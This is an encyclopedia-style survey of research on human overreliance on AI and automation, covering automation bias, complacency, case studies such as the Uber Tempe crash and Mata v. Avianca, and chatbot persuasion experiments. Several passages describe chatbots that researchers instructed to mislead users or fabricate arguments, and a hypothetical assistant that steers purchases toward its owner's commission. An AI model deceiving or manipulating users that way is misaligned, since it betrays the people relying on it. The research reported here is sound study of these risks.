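# Overreliance on AI systems: automation bias, overtrust and ceded human judgment

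## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means following an AI system, leaving it unchecked or depending on it more than its reliability warrants. A doctor overrelies by signing off on the software's wrong diagnosis when a second look at the scan would have corrected it. A driver overrelies by reading a newspaper while a car that still needs supervision steers itself. Researchers often also use the term for people who come to need a chatbot's company so much that it harms them. The opposite fault, underreliance, is rejecting a system that would have done the job better than the person does.

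Engineering psychologists studied both overreliance and underreliance on automation long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and said it can lead people to monitor automation badly or make bad decisions. They called the failure to use automation that would help "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes examples of both. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced the benefit the machines could have brought. In AI policy, "misuse" now usually means deliberate use for harm.

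Overreliance matters for safety policy because researchers and policymakers often want a person to check an AI system's outputs before they decide loans, jobs or medical treatment, as a final safeguard against the system's failures. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that this assumes people can correct those failures. But people often can't tell which outputs to reject.

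### Trust and reliance

Reliance is observable behaviour, such as following a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and exposed to harm. Either can easily occur without the other, but people conflate them in everyday speech and in some of the professional literature. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), for example, defines reliance as a measure of how much a person trusts, and potentially acts on, a model's output.

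Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, as Schoeffer and colleagues stress. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Conversely, someone who generally trusts an adviser may reject a particular piece of advice as wrong. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

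Many philosophers also distinguish relying on a machine from trusting it as one trusts a person. A climber relies on a rope and may be angry when it snaps, but has no grounds to feel betrayed, because a rope cannot make a commitment.

Trust is still a cause of reliance, and Lee and See argue that it guides how much people rely on systems too complex to understand fully. They say trust should match what the system can do; overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies this to automated driving: an overtrusting driver endangers other people on the road, while a distrustful one keeps driving manually even where the automation would drive more safely. Trust in a chatbot also has to match its purposes, because a very capable product may put its owner's interests ahead of the user's.

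A questionnaire about trust can't establish that anyone overrelies on AI, because that requires a record of what people did and when the system was right. Microsoft defines overreliance as something that can be counted in such a record. It happens when users "accept incorrect or incomplete AI outputs", as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks. Taken literally, this definition includes every accepted error, even those that no reasonable person would have caught. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it more narrowly. Its instructions for sorting incident reports count a case only if people failed to check, question or step in when they should have, and exclude cases where the AI simply made a mistake.

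The broadest use of "overreliance" is in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that an MIT-led team maintains. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who anthropomorphize, trust or rely on AI systems and become emotionally or materially dependent on them, or develop inappropriate relationships with them or expectations of them. It also covers criminals who exploit that trust to gather personal information or manipulate people, harm from using AI in critical situations such as medical emergencies, and the weakening of autonomy and social ties. Subdomain 5.2 covers the loss of human agency, in which people delegate key decisions and become disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled".

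The same subdomain therefore covers a radiologist who misses a software error and a teenager attached to a companion chatbot. No single number can measure both. Emotional dependence requires measures of wellbeing and social life. Overreliance is simple to measure when decisions have a right answer, though some of the results are uncomfortable.

### Counting the overrides

Suppose an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The person can follow correct advice, follow wrong advice, override correct advice or override wrong advice. The AI is right when the person follows correct advice or overrides correct advice. In a yes-or-no decision, the final answer is right when the person follows correct advice or overrides wrong advice. Subtracting one total from the other, in the terms that Schoeffer and colleagues set out, gives

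final accuracy = AI accuracy − correct advice overridden + wrong advice overridden

with every term a share of all decisions. A person therefore adds accuracy only if overrides of wrong advice outnumber overrides of correct advice.

Overreliance can't be measured only by how often a person follows an AI's advice. If an AI gets seven out of ten decisions right and a person follows it seven times, the person's score depends on which recommendations they follow. A person who follows the seven correct ones and overrides the rest scores 100%, while one who accepts all three wrong ones and overrides three correct ones scores 40%. Following 70% of the advice at random would give an average score of 58%.

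In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices. Participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but professional dealers and appraisers were excluded. Each participant looked at 16 listings from a German car site, with photographs, specifications and the asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had independently determined the correct answers. Participants also saw advice that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right in exactly 75% of cases, so that figure does not measure how well AI prices cars.

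Across all trials, in percent, the decisions fell out like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person followed the advice | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Person overrode the advice | 20.8 | 9.7 |
| Total | 75.0 | 25.0 |

The pair's accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%. Anyone who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored about 75%. The participants introduced roughly two errors for each one they corrected.

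The participants were both underreliant and overreliant by the usual experimental definitions, since they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. By the cruder measure of how often they followed advice, they relied on it too little, following an adviser with 75% accuracy in only 69.5% of trials. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, because they scored higher than the just under 60% expected from following advice at random at the same rate. However, their overrides lost more correct answers than they gained.

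The experiment's design limits how far these figures generalize. Participants received a fixed fee, so mistakes didn't reduce their pay, and they got no feedback to help them learn where the AI was weak. All of them had AI advice, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done alone. They may well have done better with the AI than without it, even though they did worse than the AI by itself.

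The pattern extends beyond used cars. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. On average, then, they fell short of complementarity, the usually hoped-for result in which person and machine together do better than either alone. AI may still have helped many of the people involved, because a weak decision-maker can gain a lot from a strong adviser even if the two together do worse than the adviser alone.

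### Showing more of the workings

An obvious remedy is to show people how the system reached its answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this by splitting participants into four groups of 60. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth saw everything.

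People's accuracy rose from 61.8% with the least transparent display to 66.9% with the most transparent one. They accepted correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Accuracy rose because they agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. If the AI had been less accurate than the people using it, the same shift could have lowered their accuracy.

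When the separate verdicts matched, showing them cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Two matching verdicts were much weaker support than two independent appraisals would have been, because both came from the same model and the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement carried no information about whether the advice was correct. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference to what people did. Written explanations were a little less harmful, since they increased acceptance of correct advice without detectably changing how many errors people caught.

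Mishra and colleagues suggest that the displays described the system's reasoning but gave participants no new evidence about the car. That seems right, and it fits the earlier work they review, including a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. In at least one experiment they cite, however, inconsistencies within a single explanation led people to rely less on incorrect outputs specifically. An explanation may therefore help when readers can see its flaws.

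### When the AI is nearly always right

As an AI system improves, a human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to reject correct advice. Suppose a reviewer keeps catching 39% of errors, the rate in the used-car experiment. The last column below gives the share of correct advice that this reviewer can reject before the review lowers accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Break-even rejection of correct advice |
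| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 250 | 97 | 12.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 39 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

At 99% accuracy the reviewer finds about four errors in a thousand recommendations, and rejecting more than about four of the 990 correct ones wipes out the gain. The participants who judged used cars rejected 28% of correct advice. No one should expect them to have kept that up with a near-perfect adviser, of course. Experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues review suggest that people follow good automation more readily and tend to overrely on it, so the 39% would probably fall as well. (Whether people go on checking a machine that seldom fails is the central question in research on automation bias.)

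A person who overrides an AI too often is certain to do worse than the AI alone, however well they spot its errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this happens when they follow it in fewer than 80% of cases, because it doesn't make enough errors to justify that many overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general threshold, which is twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. For an AI with 99% accuracy, the threshold is 98%.

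On accuracy alone, this is sometimes a reason to remove the reviewer, but accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose that letting a wrong recommendation stand does fifty times as much harm as overriding a correct one, as it might if the wrong recommendation sends home a patient with a treatable cancer and the needless override means one more scan. The break-even rate at 99% accuracy then rises from 0.4% to about 20%. A reviewer who overrides one correct recommendation in ten would lower accuracy badly and still be worth having. If needless overrides were instead the more harmful error, a reviewer might not be worth having even if they raised accuracy.

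### Following too often, or following at the wrong times

Appropriate reliance usually means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone looks underreliant, since the person would have done better by following the AI more. Yet researchers often find that most of such a team's errors came from accepting wrong advice, which the same definition counts as overreliance.

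A made-up example shows how both can be true. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which the person and the AI disagree, with the AI right in 70 and the person in 30. The person cannot tell which cases are which and goes with the AI in 80 of them. On average, the person accepts 56 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and rejects 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. That gives 62 correct decisions, more than the person's 30 alone but fewer than the AI's 70. Of the 38 errors, 24 come from accepting wrong advice. A researcher who counts errors would diagnose overreliance and tell the person to be more sceptical. That would lower the score, because a person who cannot tell the cases apart does best by following the AI every time.

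Judging reliance by how each choice turned out is misleading, because a person who follows the source more likely to be right has chosen well even when that source is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore define the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own. They compare this with the level of an ideal rational chooser who has the same information and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. Overreliance is a level above the ideal chooser's, and underreliance is a level below it. Because the definition is based on payoff, it can account for some errors being more serious than others, and it gives little weight to a mistaken choice between two sources with nearly equal expected payoffs.

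The researchers then split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate what the ideal chooser would score if limited to following the AI as often as the person did.

If the available clues instead reveal which answer is right, the ideal chooser follows the AI in exactly the 70 cases where it is correct and scores 100. An ideal chooser who must accept 80 of the AI's answers has to take 10 wrong ones and scores 90. The person still scores 62, so the reliance loss is 10 points and the discrimination loss is 28. Guo and colleagues would divide both by 30, the most that combining the two sources could add to the AI's 70. The person's behaviour hasn't changed, but accepting 80% of the answers is now overreliance, whereas it was underreliance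 when there were no clues.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal chooser would have gained little by consulting the human, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of roughly their own ability. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which advice to trust it less would not have addressed.

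In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them recognize when to follow it.

It also complicates the measurement, because researchers need to know what the person would have answered unaided. Schemmer and colleagues require a first answer for a related reason, because when the AI confirms what someone already thought, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. But outside the laboratory people often see the AI's suggestion before forming a view, and making them answer first may change the behaviour under study. Mishra and colleagues showed the advice from the start, as most real products do. Their participants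 accepted 61% of the wrong advice, but that figure includes both errors the advice caused and errors they would have made anyway.

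## Automation bias and complacency: failing to check the machine

To find out how many errors a machine causes, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who do the same work without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made this comparison with a simple flight simulator.

Automation bias means using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a dangerous dose because the prescribing software raised no alert. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite available evidence against it, as when a nurse gives a dangerous dose because the software recommended it.

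Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate warrants. The term usually applies where a machine does the work and a person supervises, as in a cockpit or control room, while automation bias usually applies where a machine advises and a person decides. They overlap in omission errors, because someone who has stopped monitoring the system will miss any problem it fails to detect. Researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) treats the terms as interchangeable.

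### The flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the simulator experiment, in which 80 students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the map and gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

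People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while people without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall:

| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
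| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total. People without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

The aided group handled about 11 more events correctly than the unaided group where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. On average, each failure of the aid lowered the score about four times as much as each correct prompt raised it. At these rates, an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have lowered the total score. This assumes people would have checked a less accurate aid no more often, which is doubtful.

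In their 1999 abstract, Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid "out-performed" those with it on a monitoring task. This matches the results for the six unannounced events, but someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the aid made people worse at the job overall.

Excessive trust does not seem to explain the errors, because the participants thought the aid was less reliable than it was. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. They all remembered that the gauges were perfectly accurate, but most of the time they still followed the aid over the gauges.

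People who thought the aid improved their accuracy, or who felt it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. However, they reported these beliefs after the flights, and people who hadn't noticed their mistakes may have rated the aid highly for that reason.

Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

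Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling people in training that they must verify. Teaching people about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it didn't reduce omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas a missing alert gives them no cue.

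### Where attention goes

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied how well people supervise automation while doing other tasks. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed, and participants had to notice and step in. They caught 33% of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a further experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures. They were able to do the monitoring, but they didn't keep it up when they had other work to do at the same time.

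Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Someone handling several tasks takes attention away from the one that seems to need it least. Each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next seem less worthwhile, so people check less and less until something fails. When the automation's reliability varies, they have reasons to keep checking. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that simple practice doesn't prevent either problem.

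Later experiments suggest that people make commission errors in three ways: they check only some of the available information, they see information that contradicts the machine but discount it, or they look at that information without taking it in. A record that a reviewer opened the right screen therefore doesn't establish that the reviewer checked anything.

Some researchers object to the idea of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, argue that it is a folk label that replaces one description with another. Investigators conclude that an operator missed a failure because of complacency, and their evidence for complacency is that the operator missed the failure. The label also makes a badly designed job look like a flaw in the operator's character. A related objection is that even ideal monitoring misses some failures. If a system fails once in 10,000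 hours, watching it continuously would waste a person's time, and someone who sensibly checks it now and then may well miss the failure.

Parasuraman and Manzey reply that researchers can measure complacency separately from its results. They can compare how often someone checks a system with how often the person should, then test whether performance suffers. The attention account also attributes much of complacency to workload and the machine's behaviour, which employers and designers control. This seems a good answer for laboratory work, where researchers can calculate how much checking a task needs. Accident investigators can rarely do that, so the objection still applies when they call someone complacent.

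### Causes other than too much trust

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) covers a "cognitive heuristic account" and an "overtrust account", among other subjects. Roughly, people may follow a machine to save mental effort, or because they think too highly of it. The 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, with 19,774 participants, give some support to both accounts. In a study of dermatologists, trust accounted for a substantial share of the variation in reliance on AI, but at most 24%. Radiologists in another study rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but still relied on it.

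The effort of checking is one of the better-supported causes of overreliance. In a study of hiring software, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning them that the system could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Heavy workloads, short deadlines and seeing the AI's advice first also tend to increase reliance. For example, people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

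Knowing more about AI does not always protect people from relying on it too much. In a study of 9,000 people who classified aircraft with an AI's help, those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Romeo and Conti consider experience in the relevant field the most protective factor, although in several studies experts made many of the same errors.

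Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one of them, police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgment and to doubt those that didn't. In another, people deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. The researchers attribute these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Romeo and Conti respond that confirmation bias doesn't explain why some people express doubts about an AI but follow its errors anyway. Confirmation bias is still a problem for human review, because reviewers who have it will miss the errors they share with the machine.

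One experiment on choosing healthier ingredients tested a remedy called cognitive forcing functions, designs that make users think before they can accept advice. One design asked for the user's own answer first, another made users wait, and a third showed the advice only on request. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less, which is a problem for software vendors. Romeo and Conti describe another drawback of asking for an answer first. If the AI then agrees with a doctor's first impression, the doctor may trust it too readily later.

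### Automation bias alongside better results

In medicine, as in the flight simulator, AI can introduce new errors and still improve the overall result. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates to look at. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had only ten seconds for half of the images.

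With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched from the correct side to the wrong one, in line with a wrong AI estimate. The researchers call this 7% the "automation bias rate". The 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right, so wrong estimates must mislead experts more than 7% of the time.

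In another 29 cases, an expert using the AI moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side. The switches therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though estimates improved on average. An overestimate near the threshold can lead a laboratory to test too little tumour DNA and get a false negative.

These harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. Their average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but 19 cases per condition are too few to rely much on the difference. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, which may be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. The larger problem is that nobody did the second round without AI. Some of the 38 switches may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, since people's estimates of tumour cells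 vary a good deal, and some of the overall improvement may come from practice.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening avoids that problem by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, among 105,934 women. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read a scan, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. With AI, slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), but the difference could easily be due to chance. According to Sánchez, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

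Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment shows how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead a reader, but this is compatible with the trial's result, which covers a whole screening programme in which the AI is usually right. The trial did not measure how often radiologists made errors by following the AI, and they may have done so fairly often. The trial's overall result matters more to a health service choosing between the two procedures, though the errors are still worth reducing.

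### Tempe, Mata v. Avianca and Horizon

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

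The board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and it also criticized Uber for inadequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings from inside the cars. Monitoring was the operator's main task, much as it was in the 1993 condition where participants caught nearly every failure. But those participants worked in short sessions with frequent failures, while a test driver may go for hours with nothing to do. Uber's safety plan was poor because it relied on one largely unsupervised person to stay alert through those hours.

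In Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer suing an airline over a passenger's injury used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them. The lawyer had made a commission error, and the only check had been asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepting its answer that it was. Unlike the Tempe operator, the lawyers had plenty of time, and looking up a case in a legal database takes a minute or two. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

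Others did the same despite the publicity about the case. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-fabricated material. Many involved people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, but many others involved lawyers.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that organizations can also fail to check a machine. Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon, which was conventional software rather than AI, contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

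Automation bias only partly explains the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them to defendants, which is much worse than failing to check the system. The law also made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed the computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A branch manager accused of theft therefore had to cast doubt on a system whose technical records were held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

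## Overtrust in conversational AI and emotional dependence

People often presume that a computer is working properly, and they are more likely to do so when it converses with them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning what users typed into questions. Some users confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

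People easily anthropomorphize machines, attributing to them human qualities such as understanding or care, because the clues they rely on work fairly well with other people. Someone who can explain a tax rule clearly and answer follow-up questions has generally studied it, and someone who is bluffing tends to stumble. But a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, has learned to produce plausible text and can write as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right.

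*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI advisers in one of its four experiments. Each adviser argued over text chat for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the last conversation, where the other person always started out disagreeing, human advisers won people over 65% of the time when the assigned answer was right and 33% when it was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Arguing for a wrong answer seems to have reduced the human advisers' success rate more than GPT-5's, although the experiment was too small to establish that the two drops differ.

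*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment. Trust in competence is the expectation that the assistant can do the job, and trust in alignment is the expectation that it serves the user's interests. A shopping assistant could have accurate information on every product on the market and still recommend the ones that earn a commission for the company that owns it. Checking its facts would reveal little about this bias, because every statement it made might be true.

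People also find it hard to tell whether a chatbot that gave them wrong answers was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students learned that a chatbot had given them wrong answers four times in a row. The researchers had told it to mislead them, but the students rated this explanation (5.9 on a seven-point scale) about as likely as the chatbot making mistakes (5.7).

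### When the advice is always wrong

The third experiment in that series tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. First, 420 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then reconsidered five of the questions, with about half of the students talking to a chatbot first and the rest seeing a one-line hint. The chatbot argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and every chatbot argued for the wrong answer to it.

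Some students learned after each question whether they had been right. Among them, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 67% to abandon a correct answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback therefore protected students from the unreliable chatbot, but made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from one that had been reliable.

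The students relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and generally relied on it less only when feedback exposed its errors. In an experiment without feedback that ended with a question students felt unsure about, an always-wrong chatbot persuaded 89% of them and an always-right one persuaded 90%. Students rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer mistakes, but they followed it no more often.

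In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without access to AI advice and 3% of the time with it.

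In another of these experiments, with no money at stake, access to the advice cut accuracy from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Only 17% of the people without AI declined to answer this time, so their low confidence in non-answers explains little of the difference in confidence. Since accuracy fell, the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge.

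In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people tried to solve seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People with access to a chatbot could choose whether to consult it, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

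When people consulted the chatbot, they followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

### From planted errors to everyday questions

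None of these figures measures how often chatbots mislead people in daily life, because the researchers either planted the errors or chose questions that would produce them. Shaw and Nave's results also support a more favourable reading. If a chatbot raises scores by 25 points when it is right and lowers them by 14 or 15 when it is wrong, it needs to be right only about 36% of the time to raise the average. Any good current model would easily exceed that on short puzzles. Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article from the business school where both researchers work, accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

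Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was almost always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. Someone whose chatbot has usually answered film questions correctly can reasonably accept its next answer. Even the participants' confidence of 76 out of 100 would be about right for a source that is correct three times in four. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

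Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had similar trouble finding questions that chatbots still get wrong. They planned to reuse questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves.

More worrying, people were poor at telling good answers from bad ones. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was 13 points, which is small for puzzles they could check by hand. Many everyday questions are harder to check, since people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know. They may not learn for years, if ever, whether advice about a pension or a quarrel with a sister was any good. As chatbots improve, users will see fewer errors but have no particular reason to get better at spotting them.

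The experiments by Jones and colleagues also differ from ordinary use because the researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and to make things up if necessary. Without such instructions, a chatbot that makes a mistake may drop the claim when the user objects. The result applies more directly to a system whose owner wants to change what people buy or believe. The researchers also paid nothing for correct answers, and a student has little reason to defend a view about the physics of balloons.

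### Feedback, payment and extra effort

Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together in their third experiment, with 450 people. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. Their rate of rejecting wrong advice was 42%, compared with 20% in the group that got neither. The share of puzzles solved, in percent, was as follows:

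| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback improved every score, but wrong advice still lowered scores substantially. People with both incentives scored almost 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, and the difference for the other group was about 12 points. The scores without the chatbot are less certain than the rest because they come from a single puzzle per person. The incentives seem to have made people think harder in general more than they reduced their tendency to defer to the chatbot.

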